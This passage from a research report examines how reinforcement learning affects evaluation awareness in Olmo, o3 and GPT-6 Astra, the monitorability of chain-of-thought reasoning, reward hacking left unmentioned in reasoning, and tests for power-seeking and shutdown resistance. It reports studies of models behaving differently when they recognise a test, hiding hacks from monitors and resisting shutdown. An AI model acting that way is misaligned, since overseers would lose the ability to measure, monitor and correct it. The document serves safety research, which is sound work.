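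Verbalised evaluation awareness also increases during RL outside frontier runs. The interpretability company Goodfire and AISI found that it roughly doubled between Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measures it at the models' public checkpoints, using 444 harmful or adversarial prompts. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose sharply in SFT, fell in preference training, and rose again during RL by about half on average.

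The rise during SFT probably came from the example responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written. Of those the study checked, 21% mentioned a possible test. The cause of the rise during RL is unknown. Still, the RL run was at least 100 times smaller than a frontier run, so researchers can study this effect without frontier compute.

Evaluation awareness probably had little effect on Olmo's overall safety scores. Goodfire and AISI found it in 3–6% of rollouts, and those rollouts refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often than the others. Even at the top of both ranges, awareness would raise the overall refusal rate by about 1.1 points. If 20.6% of rollouts showed awareness, with the same 18-point difference, the increase would be 3.7 points.

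The rate also depends heavily on the test. In the robot-control safety tests of *SayDo* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rate was at or near zero, even after the researchers relabelled the reasoning with a revised prompt and a second classifier. These tests differ so much from the ones used on o3 that the difference between the two models' rates is weak evidence about the effect of additional RL.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that all of these figures are lower bounds, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its output. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's verbalised awareness of being tested, and the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave.

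### Written reasoning as RL grows

Measurements like these depend on the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, being informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several laboratories, warned that larger RL runs could make it less informative. Training that rewards only the final result does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a second model can predict a model's behaviour, such as reward hacking, from its reasoning. OpenAI found little sign that monitorability declined during two frontier RL runs, which used early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. According to the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, it rose at the start of both runs and then stayed mostly steady. It dipped in the middle of the Codex Max run, but changes in monitorability largely followed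 the length of the reasoning. OpenAI did not rule out a decline in much larger runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's system card calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack. OpenAI does not attribute the decrease to RL, and Forkast, a news site, points to Astra's recurrent design, whose internal traces are harder to read. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitoring comes from tests that instructed it to do so, and OpenAI says the model is better aligned overall. The decrease is a reason to test larger RL runs, but it doesn't show that RL was the cause.

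Small experiments suggest another possible cause. Golechha and colleagues found that some models hacked without mentioning it in their reasoning, and that this happened more often when training strongly penalised drift from a reference copy of the model. They had only a few runs and make no firm causal claim. Some recent training recipes omit this penalty, so the problem may also be specific to certain setups.

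### Effects that small runs may miss or create

Small runs are better for finding out what causes an effect. Jose and Stastny could add an inoculation prompt, keep the rest of the setup the same, and repeat the comparison five times. OpenAI saw evaluation awareness rise during a frontier run, but it had no second o3 trained the same way on different tasks, so the rise could depend on the amount of RL, the choice of tasks, or both.

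But a small run may never produce the behaviour that matters. A model is more likely to find a rare loophole in a run with many more rollouts, and RL can then reinforce exploiting it. Some hacks also require long rollouts or skills that small models lack. Finding no reward hacking in a small run is therefore weak evidence that a frontier run will be free of it.

Artificial setups can also overstate a problem. Jose and Stastny described the hacks to the model, used tests that an honest solution would fail, and continued training until nearly every rollout hacked. A developer who noticed such a high rate in production would probably fix the environment. The results show what can happen when hacking goes unchecked, but not how often a production run reaches that point. They are more useful for choosing which remedies to test at scale.

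### What outside researchers would need

Olmo's public checkpoints let outsiders study how the model's behaviour changes during training, which they couldn't do with only the finished model. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) compares 16 versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, 13 of them from partway through RL. Each version is given the same 76 tasks, which test for behaviour such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. But checkpoints alone aren't enough to explain why a behaviour changes. The study of Olmo's evaluation awareness traced the increase during SFT to the training examples, but couldn't do the same for the increase during RL because the RL rollouts weren't public.

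Researchers would also need to know how much RL compute went into each checkpoint. Evaluation awareness in o3 rose by 18.6 percentage points. If RL compute grew tenfold over the same period, awareness rose by 18.6 points per tenfold increase in compute. If compute grew a thousandfold, the rate was 6.2 points per tenfold increase. These two rates would lead to very different expectations for the next run, even before allowing for changes in the tasks.

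Access to production environments would help researchers explain why replications get different results. Golechha and colleagues had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's environments and post-training. When they found weaker and less consistent misalignment, they couldn't tell whether the model, the environments or the post-training was responsible. Running their open models in Anthropic's environments, or Claude in theirs, would separate the effect of the model from that of the tasks.

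Developers have reasons not to publish all of this, since environments are commercially valuable and a checkpoint from before safety training could be dangerous. They could instead give outside researchers supervised access. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research assessed OpenAI's analysis of RL runs in which graders had accidentally seen the models' written reasoning. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis and noted that Anthropic had made similar mistakes.

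Repeating a developer's measurements is more demanding than reviewing its analysis, because outsiders would need to run their own tests on checkpoints from before, during and after RL. The tests would also have to be realistic enough that models don't easily recognise them as tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes one such test, which simulates a coding agent working inside an AI company.
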